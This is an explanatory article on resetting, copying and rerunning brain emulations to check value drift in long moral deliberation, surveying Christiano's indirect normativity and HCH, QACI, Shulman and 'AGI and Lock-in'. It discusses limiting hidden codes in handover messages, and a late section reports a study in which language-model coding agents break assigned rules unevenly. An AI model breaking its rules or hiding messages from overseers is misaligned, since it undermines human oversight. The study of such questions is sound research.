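# Memory resets, parallel copies and reruns as checks on emulated minds that deliberate about humanity's values

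## What problem are resets, copies and reruns meant to solve?

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Most writing about emulations discusses them as a source of labour, since an emulated engineer could work faster than a living one and a company could run a thousand copies of her at once. Some of it considers whether emulated people might instead think through what humanity should value in the long run and pass their conclusions, or at least their arguments, to everyone else.

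Minds that think for a very long time may change in ways nobody wanted, and their conclusions may depend on luck. Because an emulation is software, whoever runs it can restart it from a stored record, run many copies side by side, or repeat its thinking under altered conditions, none of which is possible with a committee of living philosophers.

### What an emulation is, and how far the technology has got

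The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches the outputs of the system it models, while an emulation produces those outputs by running the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. This difference matters for questions of value because we want to learn what a person would conclude about something she has not yet thought through, which is where a model of her past opinions is least reliable.

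Nobody has emulated a human brain. Tracing every connection in one is far beyond current technology and budgets, according to a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, described in Universal-Sci's *Scientists can copy parts of your brain* (November 2026). Existing working models either simulate very small brains or don't copy any particular person's brain. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems showed a model of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, controlling a simulated body. It walked and groomed itself but could not form a memory, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. They generated the connections statistically from brain-scan data and held them fixed, so the model does not reproduce any person's actual wiring and cannot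 learn. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, puts a functional digital twin of the human brain on a twenty-year horizon.

Both models lack plasticity, the capacity of connections between neurons to change with experience. A deliberator, an emulation tasked with thinking through questions of value, would need plasticity because a mind that cannot learn cannot follow an argument to a new conclusion. But plasticity would also let the deliberator's values change while it worked.

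### Why anyone would ask emulated people about values

Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity puts off irreversible choices until it has a better idea of what to aim for. Few governments or companies would wait centuries for this. Emulated deliberators are attractive partly because they would shorten the wait to something people might tolerate. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, assumes that emulations could run faster than living brains. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation would live through a thousand years in one calendar year. An online memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, mentions taking part in a long reflection and providing a "ground-truth" for human values as possible roles for emulations, but it leaves both aside to look at nearer-term uses.

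The results of the deliberation might also last a very long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that advanced AI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It uses "lock-in" to mean the point at which a previously uncertain feature of the long-term future becomes largely settled. It adds that emulation would let people preserve entire human minds and ask them about later choices. If a decision about values may stand for that long, a thousand years of thought beforehand is short by comparison, and an error in that thought would be very hard to undo.

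Suppose some organisers emulate an ethicist and ask her how much weight we should give to benefits for people who would otherwise never exist.

Let *w* be the weight given to a good year in the life of a newly created person, from 0 if it counts for nothing to 1 if it counts as much as a good year for someone already alive. Suppose a government can either give ten million living people one extra good year each, for a total of 10 million good years, or adopt a policy that creates a million additional people who live eighty good years each, for a total of 80 million good years multiplied by *w*. The second option is better whenever *w* is above one eighth. People who might live in the far future could outnumber the living many times over, so even a small *w* can determine a good deal of long-term policy.

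Someone who never exists misses nothing, which suggests that *w* should be 0. Yet most people think it wrong to create a child who is certain to suffer terribly. If the suffering of a merely possible person counts against creating her, it is hard to explain why her happiness would not count in favour. Full weight also has a problem. If the value of a population is the sum of the good in its members' lives, then some enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one of people who live very well, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Philosophers who know all of these arguments still disagree, so the organisers have no agreed answer to check the ethicist's work against and can only judge the process that produced it.

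That process could take two forms. In one, the ethicist thinks for a thousand subjective years (years as she experiences them), losing memories only through ordinary forgetting. In the other, she works in stretches of forty hours, and after each stretch the organisers restore her to the state she was in before the first. A thousand years is about 8.8 million hours, so the same amount of thinking would fill some 219,000 stretches. At a thousandfold speed, each stretch would take less than two and a half minutes of calendar time.

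### Drift and contingency

Drift is change in a deliberator's values or judgement that its starting self would not accept as learning. The definition leaves out learning because the ethicist is supposed to change her mind, or there would be little reason to ask her. If she moves from a *w* of 0 to a *w* of one half because she has found a flaw in an argument, and her starting self would agree on seeing the flaw, she has learned something. If she makes the same move because three centuries alone have worn away her concern for anyone in particular, her starting self would object, and the change is drift. An outside observer would need separate tests to tell the two apart.

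The risk of drift comes from running the mind, not from damage to a stored file. Finnveden and colleagues point out that digital error correction could preserve the information in a set of values almost indefinitely. But humans seem to hold their values as a distributed mixture of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, and an emulation of a human brain would inherit that arrangement. There may therefore be no separate component that engineers could freeze while the rest went on learning. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of drift is uncertain, and no human has lived for a thousand years to provide evidence.

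Contingency is the dependence of a conclusion on accidents, such as the order in which the deliberator met the arguments. Comparing the ethicist at the end with the ethicist at the start can, at least in principle, reveal drift, but detecting contingency requires comparing the actual run with other runs that could have happened.

Drift and contingency can each occur without the other. Suppose that a thousand years of solitude affects the ethicist in the same way whichever book she opens first. By the fourth century she has stopped picturing people and pictures only totals, and she arrives at a *w* of 1. The outcome could not easily have been different, so there is little or no contingency. But the change is still drift, because her starting self, reading the record, would see that no argument had caused it. She had lost a part of her moral sense and had then reasoned competently without it.

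Even within a single forty-hour stretch, the order in which she reads can change her answer without any drift in her values. On the first morning she reads the argument about the suffering child and builds her view around it. She later treats the repugnant conclusion as an oddity that she can explain away, and finishes near a *w* of 1. If she had read about the repugnant conclusion first, she would have built her view around avoiding it and finished near 0.2. She cares about the same things at the end of the week as at the beginning, and her starting self would accept either chain of reasoning as her own.

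The two can also combine, as when a stray thought in the twelfth year grows into an obsession that another run would have escaped. If she came to a *w* near 1 by luck, it might still be correct, but she would have less reason to be confident in it, because an equally careful version of her would have reported something else. It is unclear how common such cases would be. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that most humans might end up with fairly similar ideas about what is good if they thought for long enough, in which case the accidents along the way would make little difference to their conclusions.

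### What each check is for

All three checks begin with a saved state, a complete record of an emulation at one moment, from which the organisers can restart it. A session runs from when the emulation starts from a saved state until it stops, and its length is measured in the deliberator's own time. The ethicist's forty hours and her thousand years are both sessions.

A reset ends one session and starts the next from the earlier saved state, so memories of the first do not carry over. Resets are meant to limit drift in a person's values. Values have little time to change in forty hours, and the reset erases any change before it can build up across sessions.

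Shulman described the procedure in 2010 for other purposes. One was productivity. An employer could save a worker at her most alert, start a copy for each short job, and delete it when the job was done. Another was loyalty. Copies that consented to deletion after a limited time would have no chance to diverge in their values, and a state could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with them. Shulman saw that such a force might uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Any change in values is unwelcome in a police force of this kind, so a reset removes nothing its commander wants to keep. Resets suit the ethicist's work less well because they also erase whatever she has learned.

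The organisers can reduce that loss with handover notes, the written material they allow one session to pass to the next. Without them, each of 219,000 sessions would be a first attempt at the same question. Notes let later sessions build on earlier ones, but they also let an earlier session influence how a later one thinks. Designs for chains of short sessions differ mainly in what they let one session pass to the next.

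Copies are several emulations started from the same saved state. They are a check on the random errors any thinker makes, such as a dropped premise, a bad sum or an afternoon of poor concentration. If most copies avoid a given error, a majority vote will usually discard it. Finnveden and colleagues also propose such a vote against drift, where the drift is effectively random and pushes different minds in different directions. They specify a large number of systems with slightly different backgrounds, each judging independently. The backgrounds need to differ because software with no element of chance always gives the same output for the same input, so a hundred exact copies of the ethicist, in identical rooms with identical books, could all give the same answer.

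A rerun repeats a deliberation from the same starting point, usually with something deliberately changed, to test how contingent the outcome is. The organisers might reverse the reading list, leave out one thought experiment, or give the ethicist a different partner to argue with, and then see whether *w* changes. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests a related arrangement in which an institution informs several copies in different ways, lets some of them advise on how to inform the others, and has them all discuss the right answer. The discussion is meant to reduce contingency. To measure it, the organisers could instead keep the runs separate, since the conclusions of copies that have talked to one another no longer show where each would have ended up alone.

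Parallel copies and reruns are easy to confuse because every rerun uses a copy, but a vote is the wrong way to test for contingency. Suppose sixty copies of the ethicist read about the suffering child first and finish near 1, while forty read about the repugnant conclusion first and finish near 0.2, and none makes a mistake. A majority vote returns the higher figure only because the organisers gave more copies that reading order. If they compared the two groups instead, they would find that the result depends on the order, which is more useful to know.

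None of these methods can correct shared bias, which is an error already present in the saved state and therefore in every copy made from it. The ethicist may have grown up among people who assumed that large families are a blessing, or she may have been mildly depressed in the month of her scan and inclined to think poorly of life. A reset returns her to that condition. The copies would agree with one another partly because of the bias, and a new reading list would not remove it. To notice it, the organisers would need someone who does not share it, perhaps an emulation of a different person or some of the living people on whose behalf she is thinking.

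## How would a chain of short sessions work?

The ethicist could do her thousand subjective years of thinking in one session, or in about 219,000 forty-hour sessions. Writers on emulation and AI have described versions of both, though few had a moral philosopher in mind. The length of a session limits how much she can use from earlier ones, because a short session leaves little time for reading.

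### One session with no resets

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2012) took the single long session about as far as it can go. He wanted a goal for a powerful AI that someone could write down in mathematics. Under "indirect normativity", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a designer specifies a process for finding out what is good instead of listing what is good, and the AI acts on the result. Christiano used a person's thinking as that process.

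The definition starts from detailed brain-imaging data. It picks out the emulation that explains the data and places it in a hypothetical environment with a computer of unlimited power. The person inside can think, write programs and run them for as long as she needs. She then specifies a calculation that produces a single number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible. She can make the number depend on what the AI does to the world, so the AI ends up pursuing whatever she decided was valuable. The AI would only have to estimate what she would decide, without running any of this, much as we can be confident that she would oppose torture without waiting for her to finish.

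Christiano did not think this was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed that, as far as he knew, it was the first goal that was both precise and "not terrible", meaning that an AI could pursue it without restrictions and not obviously cause a disaster.

Nothing in the design ends the session or removes a memory, so the person has to guard against her own drift. One objection compares her to someone whom a kidnapper shuts in a box for life with one moral question to answer. After ten years she might be resentful or mentally ill, and she might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would not stay in a bare box. Early on, she would make herself extremely pleasant surroundings and create a community to work with, from emulations of herself, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations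 of worlds like Earth.

But the community does not exist when she starts. She has to create its members, organise them so that they get something done, and keep both their values and her own from drifting. Critics thought this far too hard for one person. Building the community herself also makes the outcome sensitive to her earliest decisions, since the surroundings she creates in the first week will influence all her later ones. She might also create such agreeable company that she never addresses the question.

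Christiano conceded that her values could change in other ways. No real computer has unlimited power, so she would soon work out that she was in a hypothetical situation, and he expected that this discovery would change his own views on how much hypothetical people matter morally. It would be awkward for our ethicist because she is deciding how much weight, *w*, to give to people who may never exist, and she would have just learned that she was arguably one of them.

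The only firm precaution he discussed was a mechanical time limit. The environment could stop any program that ran for longer than, say, a million years, so that she would not hang the machine by accident. Even this limit had to have exceptions, because she would eventually need to run calculations of any length. Christiano later listed a minor concern, that the definition relies on the decisions of hypothetical humans very unlike the ones we know. Short sessions are a way to avoid relying on such people.

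### Hourly resets and a library

The simplest design with resets dates from June 2011. The organisers find an exceptionally ethical and clever scientist, emulate her, and run her at very high speed. Her mission is to take over the world, or at least to ensure that advanced AI turns out well for it. After every subjective hour, the organisers restore her to her original state. She can leave her successor any information she likes in the form of a virtual book or library.

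The restriction to text matters because a book carries only what its author managed to put into words, and the organisers can read it too. They could in principle copy some of her memories across directly, but that would also bring moods and attachments.

In a one-hour session, someone reading 250 words a minute could read 15,000 words and do nothing else. If each session added 300 words to a book that every successor read in full, reading would take up the whole hour after fifty sessions, leaving no time for work. The scientist therefore has to spend part of each session cutting old material or indexing it so that her successor can find the relevant page without reading the rest.

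People who discussed the design in 2011 suggested changing the session length or the number of participants. A subjective week would allow a proper write-up and might still be too short for much change of personality. The organisers might also restore a small community of scholars together, who would argue for a week and then all forget it. Apart from any effect on drift, colleagues with different backgrounds can notice mistakes that a solitary scientist would make every time.

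The choice of saved state matters a lot, because the scientist starts every session in the mood she was in when the organisers saved her. A sensible volunteer would ask for some trial runs first and pick a good day to be saved.

### Saved states that include new learning

In Shulman's scheme, the employer makes that choice by saving each emulation regularly and identifying when it was most productive. *The Impact of Running People on Computers* applies the same idea to thinking. It describes finding a person at their intellectual or creative best, giving them an hour on a new situation, and running many such hours in parallel on different approaches to a problem.

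Some jobs take longer than a peak lasts, often because the worker has to learn something first. Shulman proposes that the worker learn the material, and that the employer then take a new snapshot and make copies from it to do short pieces of the job. The ethicist could spend a month reading the literature on population ethics. The organisers would save her at the end of the month, when she was rested, and start every later session from that snapshot, so she would remember the reading and not need notes about it.

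She isn't reset during the month. If it left her a little more cynical, every later copy would begin that way. How much this matters depends on how often the organisers take a new snapshot. If they never do, every session starts from the same point, as in the hourly design. If they take one at the end of every session and start the next from it, she lives one continuous life with no resets.

The organisers could test a snapshot before adopting it. Shulman describes using exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software to establish a worker's loyalties. He also imagines putting thousands or millions of copies through different methods of education and using the best performers as the template for the next generation. That works for engineers, because an employer can measure their performance. But if organisers kept the copies of an ethicist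 they thought reasoned best, they could easily end up keeping the ones they agreed with.

Shulman proposes his strictest limits on messages for teams that would inspect rival powers' territory under a treaty. The powers would regularly return the inspectors to saved states, so that no inspector carried secrets home, and would allow them only short, public messages, which leave little room for codes. Organisers worried about hidden messages passing between sessions could limit handover notes in the same way, though a philosopher would find it hard to work within those limits.

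### A tree of copies

In the library design, each session builds on the last. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (2018, first posted in January 2016) describes a tree of copies in which questions go down and answers come back up. A man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

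The arrangement can work if Hugh answers what he can and splits the rest into simpler parts. If he simply passes his question on, every copy will do the same and nobody will do any work. For example, a mathematician who cannot prove a theorem may see that it would follow from three smaller results. She sends each result to a copy of herself, who proves it or splits it again, and then she combines their proofs. A copy who gets stuck can report that. Questions can also carry a record of where they came from, so that nobody waits for an answer that depends on her own. The copies cannot see one another's work, so they might prove the same small result thousands of times in different branches.

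The ethicist might split her question about *w* in a similar way. One copy could consider whether the wrongness of creating a suffering child implies a reason to create a happy one. Another could work out what a theory has to give up to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Each would start from the same saved state, see only her own question, and leave behind only her answer. The organisers would pause the ethicist at the top while the others worked, and she would then combine their answers.

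Exact HCH is impossible because it needs infinitely many copies. A finite version must limit each copy's time and the number of levels. One reader of Christiano's post asked what a ten-level tree could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion working days, or three million years. If every copy asked all her questions at once, and there were enough hardware to run a billion emulations together, the whole tree would finish in the time one emulation takes to live ten days, which is less than a quarter of an hour at a thousand times human speed.

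Christiano guessed that this tree could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if copies could pass on pointers to material without reading all of it. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The questioner pointed out that one day is not enough to become fluent even in calculus. They disagree about whether large intellectual problems can be broken into pieces that a newcomer can handle in a day, and Christiano's guess about physics does not settle whether ethical problems can be.

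The definition of HCH also has a logical gap, because it refers to itself and more than one pattern of answers can satisfy it. For example, the machine could return an answer so persuasive that whoever reads it gives the same answer. Christiano accepted that, unless the questions eventually run out, the definition allows a whole class of solutions, and someone would have to rule out the bad ones. Organisers running real emulations to a fixed depth would avoid this ambiguity, because the copies at the bottom have nobody to consult, but copies could still pass a persuasive mistake up the tree.

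### One day, many messages

QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", combines features of the library and the tree. Like Christiano's 2012 proposal, it is a way to define a goal for an AI. Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson give the mathematics in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*.

In the introductory version, a user sits down at her computer and a program generates a one-gigabyte file of random data, partly from her webcam, called the "question". She has a day to think before she sends back her own file, the "answer". Her actual answer hardly matters. The random data are very unlikely to occur anywhere else, so a formula can use them to locate that file, computer and day. The AI then works out what she would have answered if the file had contained something different, such as a request for the goal the AI should pursue, followed by enough blank spaces to fill the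 gigabyte.

Each new text in the file produces another version of the same day. The user starts every version in the same state, with no memory of the others, so the design doesn't need a separate step to erase memories.

Her answer can be prose or a formula, and the formula can include a call for another version of the day with her notes in the file. The user in that version can make a further call, and the calls can nest to any depth. The chain stops when an answer opens with an agreed phrase meaning that she has finished. She can also branch out, for example by requesting fifty chains, each starting from a different prompt, and then one more chain to read all the results.

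A chain of millions of days will include some rare accidents. The user might go for a walk and be hit by a truck, so that no answer arrives, or she might spill coffee on the keyboard and produce nonsense that the program treats as a formula. One proposed remedy is to put a thousand slightly different versions of the question to a thousand copies of the user at each step. Software would discard missing or garbled answers and pass on the rest. It can easily detect a blank file but would let a fluent bad argument through, so whoever reads the file next must still judge the content.

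A gigabyte holds about 170 million words of plain English. Someone reading for sixteen hours at 250 words a minute would get through roughly one seven-hundredth of it. The proposal allows for this by letting the file contain software, which each session can improve for the next, so the user would open something more like a searchable archive than a letter.

Leake and Persson tighten the rules for messages. The question and the answer must have the same length, because the formula replaces one string of bits with another of equal size. Each answer carries a signature computed from both the question and the answer, which ties them together. The formal version also outputs a rule that scores the actions open to the AI, instead of the introductory version's utility function, which scores possible outcomes.

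The proposal has a moral purpose. *the qaci alignment plan table of contents* groups some of the posts about it under the heading of implementing a long reflection or "CEV" (coherent extrapolated volition), which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer.

### Three days with the ethicist

With a real emulation, the organisers would not need the random file or the formula that locates it. They could save the ethicist's state at eight o'clock one morning, as she sat at a desk with a computer, and put a different file on the computer each time they started her. At a thousand times normal speed, each of her days would take about 86 seconds.

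On the first day the file contains the question about *w* and a line marking this as the first session. She lists the arguments she knows and notices that most people want a new person's misery to count fully against creating that person, but want their happiness to count for little or nothing in favour. In the evening she writes this up in a three-page note, as a rule in which each bad year of a new life counts as minus one and each good year as *w*, with *w* set at 0. She asks for another session that will receive the note, and the organisers restore her.

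It is eight o'clock again, and the file now opens with three pages in her own style that she does not remember writing. She tries the rule on the policy that would create a million people with eighty good years each, adding two bad years to each life to be realistic. The good years contribute nothing and the bad years contribute minus 2 million, so the policy counts as bad under the rule, even though all of these people would be glad to be alive. Almost any birth would count as bad for the same reason. She changes the rule so that good and bad years offset each other within a life before any weighting. A life that is bad on balance then counts in full, and a life that is good on balance is weighted by *w*.

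With *w* at 0, the policy now scores zero, which looks better. After lunch she compares two policies that would create different people. One creates a million people with seventy-eight good years each on balance, and the other creates a different million with five each. Both score zero under the rule, but she thinks the first is plainly better. So either *w* is above 0 or she needs a separate rule for choosing between groups of possible people. She replaces the three pages with five new ones and keeps one line on why the first rule failed.

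On the third day, she finishes reading the five pages by half past eight. Her only evidence that the original rule failed is a line in the file, and she spends an hour reconstructing the reason. Then she tries to write the separate rule. Each version seems right until she thinks of another example, and she begins to suspect that her answer depends on which example she considered first. Instead of another draft, she hands over a request to start a thousand copies, give each of them the five pages with a different example at the top, and discard any blank replies.

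Reading a thousand replies of 240 words each would fill a sixteen-hour day. She therefore adds thirty-two more sessions, which each summarise about thirty replies, and a last session that reads the thirty-two summaries.

About four minutes and twenty seconds of calendar time have passed. She has not found a value for *w*, but she has eliminated one rule and identified a question she does not trust herself to answer alone.

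### A judge restarted for each case

All of these designs have some task that continues from one session to the next. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an arrangement in which the mind runs only when needed. An institution stores its goals as one or more minds, which could be emulations of its founders. When the goals do not clearly cover a situation, the institution starts a mind from its original state to act as judge, explains the case, and asks for a decision. The session lasts as long as the case requires.

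The judge has had no experiences since the institution saved her that could have made her drift, but the briefing itself could. If the world has changed a lot since then, she may have to learn a lot before she can understand the case, and any complex case can be fairly summarized in several ways that might lead to different rulings. For important decisions, the institution would therefore have many differently briefed copies discuss the case, and would vary the order in which each receives the evidence and arguments. *AGI and Lock-in* expects this to remove much of the arbitrariness, though perhaps not all.

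Everyone else in the institution then follows the ruling. If the copies cannot agree, the institution can pick an option that is not the best but is clearly not a disaster, and can keep its members away from the argument that caused the disagreement. An institution that wants above all to stay the same may accept that. But organisers who had asked the ethicist about *w* would be discarding the argument they most needed to examine.

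*AGI and Lock-in* describes a different arrangement for research and engineering, where people need long experience to be useful. The researcher works through a long session, and copies who have spent much less time on the topic must approve every new insight or design. A philosopher could work under the same supervision, as long as her supervisors could follow the argument.

### The designs side by side

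| Design | Session length | What the next session receives | What the design erases | Who combines the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's unlimited deliberation | As long as the person wants | Everything, since there is only one session | Nothing | The person, with any community she creates |
| Scientist with hourly resets | One subjective hour; a week as a suggested variant | A virtual book or library | All memories of the hour | Each successor, as reader and editor of the library |
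| Shulman's saved workers | Short tasks, for example under an hour | Whatever the worker had learned before the latest snapshot | Memories of each short task | Whoever divided up the job |
| Christiano's HCH | A fixed limit, such as one day | A question going down, an answer coming up | Everything except the answer | The copy who asked |
| Leake and Persson's QACI | One day in the introductory version | A message of fixed size, such as one gigabyte, which may contain software | All memories of the day | Software filters the answers and a later session interprets them |
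| Rebooted judge in *AGI and Lock-in* | As long as the case requires | A summary of the case | Everything since the original state | The copies, in discussion |

Only Christiano's 2012 proposal and QACI give the person the main task of working out what is valuable, and both give the result to an AI as its goal. The scientist with hourly resets already has good values, and the resets are meant to preserve them while she deals with the world. Shulman wrote about labour and loyalty, and *AGI and Lock-in* is about whether institutions could keep their goals stable for a very long time. HCH is less clear. Christiano offered it as the best way he then knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", which sounds like moral philosophy. But Pace, in an entry also titled *Humans Consulting HCH*, places it in discussions of iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI systems on the judgements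 of people who have AI help. The practical versions in Christiano's post replace the copies of Hugh with a prediction algorithm, a reinforcement learner or a market.

These purposes affect how thoroughly anyone could test a design before relying on it. An employer can count finished tasks, and an institution can stage a crisis to see whether its judge stays loyal. Christiano's example for HCH was general relativity, and anyone who ran the tree could look up whether its physics was right. The ethicist's organisers could also try their chain on physics questions, but a good result would show only that notes and copies can sustain an argument in physics.

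## How much drift do short sessions prevent?

A reset undoes only the changes inside the deliberator since the organisers saved her state. How much drift it prevents therefore depends on what would have changed her values and how much of that change the handover notes can reintroduce.

### What changes people's values

*AGI and Lock-in* lists four things that typically change people's values: bodily conditions such as starvation, ageing (whose effects are partly predictable), giving in to social pressure, and learning something new or thinking about a new argument. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* summarises the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who looked instead at the circumstances in which values change: wars, economic crises and pandemics, the physical decline of old age, and life events such as marrying, becoming a parent or retiring.

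An ethicist in a quiet virtual study would avoid most of Schwartz's occasions with or without resets. The organisers control her simulated body, so they can keep her fed and rested. Boredom and loneliness would be harder to control over a thousand years. A reset removes both by restoring her to her state on the morning the organisers saved her. It also prevents her from ageing more than forty hours beyond that state.

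Resets only partly protect her from social pressure. A reset erases her memory of any colleague who pressured her, so the pressure cannot build up over the years. But if the same organisers greet her every morning with the same obvious hopes about *w*, she may still yield a little in each session.

Resets are least effective against drift caused by information and argument, because the notes are meant to restore some of what she learned. An argument that changes her for the worse can also return through the notes.

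### Mental age and the pace of change

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson argues that brains become less flexible with experience, like other complex systems that adapt to particular surroundings. He predicts that within "a subjective few centuries" emulations could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. A single session of a thousand years would run well past that point.

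Hanson was writing about jobs, and the figure is an extrapolation, since no brain has worked for two centuries. A mind that loses flexibility may keep its values, but it will also keep them in the face of good arguments. By her fifth century, the ethicist might have stopped drifting only because arguments no longer changed her mind. Hanson also expects older emulations to be more trusting and agreeable and to prefer peace to excitement, which could alter how she compares a quiet life with an eventful one. Resets would keep her at the mental age she had when the organisers saved her, when she could still change her mind.

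Surveys of living adults show how fast values change over years, though not over centuries. In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024) analysed answers collected between 2008 and 2019 from 10,860 people aged 25 to 70. On average, universalism, which they measured by how highly people rated a world at peace, freedom and equality, changed fastest. It rose by 0.021 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores spread) a year. At that pace, values would change by about one ten-thousandth of a standard deviation in forty hours, too little for any questionnaire to detect.

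But changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. In earlier studies that Smallenbroek and Stanciu review, people's scores correlated at 0.75 with their own scores from six weeks before, and at 0.56 after one to two years. A correlation of 1 would mean everyone had kept their place relative to everyone else. Some of the shortfall must be noise in the questionnaires, especially at six weeks, but individuals probably change much more than the averages do.

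People's values also keep changing for longer than many researchers had assumed. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used German surveys that ran for 18 and 26 years and found that all the values they measured changed up to about the age of 40, though more slowly than in youth. The values people care about most seem to be the most stable. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, found this pattern among 2,875 Australians over two years. This suggests that the ethicist's deepest commitments are probably more stable than *w*, because few people have a firm view on the weight of merely possible people, let alone count it among the things they care about most.

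### Multiplying the losses

Christiano later suggested a way to put numbers on this kind of change. His 2012 proposal used a hypothetical person, but this one involved real people, whom an AI would keep safe while they deliberated however they liked. For each short period, such as an hour, a person would look at who she has become and say what percentage of her value she lost by being replaced with that person. Much later, when she has become wise enough to judge the AI, she would score what it did. The AI's utility would be that score multiplied by the share of value that survived each hour.

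He multiplied the figures because adding them would let good hours make up for a disastrous one. If someone killed her and put a robot accomplice in her place, the sum could still be high after enough pleasant hours with the robot, but the product would stay at zero. He expected most hourly losses to be extremely small, and he thought this way of combining the figures had many problems.

Christiano wanted the score to expose tampering, but the same arithmetic can also show the effect of resets. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the ethicist loses 0.01% of what she values in each hour of thought. After *n* hours, the share left is 0.9999<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 37% after 10,000 hours and about 2% after 40,000.

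Now suppose she works in forty-hour sessions. She loses about 0.4% in each, and the reset restores all of it except what the notes carry forward. If that is 5% of the loss, the lasting loss is about 0.02% a session. After 1,000 sessions, which is the same 40,000 hours, 82% remains.

| Hours of thought | Forty-hour sessions | Share left without resets | Share left with resets, if 5% of each loss passes on |
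|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 250 | 37% | 95% |
| 40,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 82% |
| 400,000 | 10,000 | Almost nothing | 14% |
| 2,000,000 | 50,000 | Almost nothing | Less than 0.01% |

On these assumptions, resets make drift twenty times slower, but they stop it only if nothing harmful passes from one session to the next. The ethicist's thousand years would take 219,000 sessions. For her to finish with 90% of her values intact, the notes could pass on no more than about one part in 8,000 of the loss from each session.

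Shorter sessions would not help by themselves. In a twenty-hour session she would lose half as much, but she would need twice as many sessions, so the total loss passed on through the notes would be the same. Session length matters in this calculation only if it changes the share that gets through, which it might, since someone with only an hour to work must take more on trust from her predecessors.

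### Are the losses constant and independent?

At a steady loss of 0.01% an hour, the ethicist would lose 58% of what she values in one year of continuous running. The surveys give no evidence that ordinary adults change so fast. The rate might also fall as she settles in. If it began at 0.01% an hour and halved every 1,000 hours, she would keep about 87% however long she ran, and resets would help little.

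Many changes do not last, either. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) compared two explanations of why people answer the same survey question differently from one year to the next. In one, temporary influences push people away from a fixed baseline. In the other, changes tend to persist and later changes build on them. The paper tested both against 536 sets of answers from the US General Social Survey, in which people answered each question three times, about two years apart. The fixed baseline fitted better in 71% of the sets and lasting change in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. If the ethicist is like most of these respondents, many of her losses would reverse, and multiplying them all together exaggerates the damage.

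Four years is a short time to look for lasting change, though. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence, from surveys that ran for longer, that attitudes and values do change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* may reconcile the two findings. It reports that change within a person is common but usually small across 609 survey items in five countries. Spending centuries alone with one question would be a larger transition than marriage or retirement. The surveys therefore support the idea that forty hours is a safe length for a session, but they provide very little evidence about the thousand-year alternative.

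Multiplication also assumes that each hour's loss is independent of the others, but one loss might make others more likely. Once the ethicist has lost interest in individual people, she has less reason to resist further changes. A loss might instead prompt a correction, as when she notices that she has become cynical and takes a week off.

Another difficulty arises if each hour's self is judged only by the self of an hour before. She could move a long way in steps that each seem acceptable and end up as someone her original self would reject. Nobody can notice a loss of 0.01%, so she would report zero every hour, and the score would stay at 100% while her values wore away.

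People also seem to be bad at judging how much they change over longer periods. In *The end of history illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, who reported changing a lot in the past decade but expected to change relatively little in the next. In *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, Jarrett (2013) objected that the study relied on people's memories of their past selves and had no data on how much they had really changed. If he is right, the respondents may have misremembered the past instead of misjudging the future, which would be just as much of a problem for a scoring method that relies on self-assessment. With an emulation, the organisers could avoid depending on memory by starting the original saved state and asking her what she thinks of her later self.

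### Random and directional drift

Christiano's score measures how much value the ethicist has lost but not which way she moved, and the direction matters a lot over many sessions. Suppose each session's notes shift her estimate of *w* by 0.001. If the shifts are equally likely to go up or down, most of them cancel out, and she would typically be about 0.03 from where she started after 1,000 sessions and about 0.1 after 10,000. If every shift is upward, 1,000 sessions would take her from 0 to 1, the whole length of the scale.

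Organisers could also average away much of the random drift by running many separate chains of sessions, because it differs from one chain to another. Averaging would not remove directional drift, which moves all the chains the same way.

At least some human drift has a direction. In the Dutch survey, universalism rose at every age that Smallenbroek and Stanciu examined. The ethicist's *w* might creep upwards in every chain merely because people tend to become more inclusive in their concern as they age. Drift in some AI systems is similarly lopsided. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents built on language models a rule to follow while they worked. It found strong evidence that the agents break some rules much more readily than others, and names the models' own values as one likely factor.

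### What gets through the notes

The result depends more on the share of harm that passes through the notes than on session length, and nobody can measure that share for emulations. But researchers can restart a language-model agent with or without the record of an earlier run.

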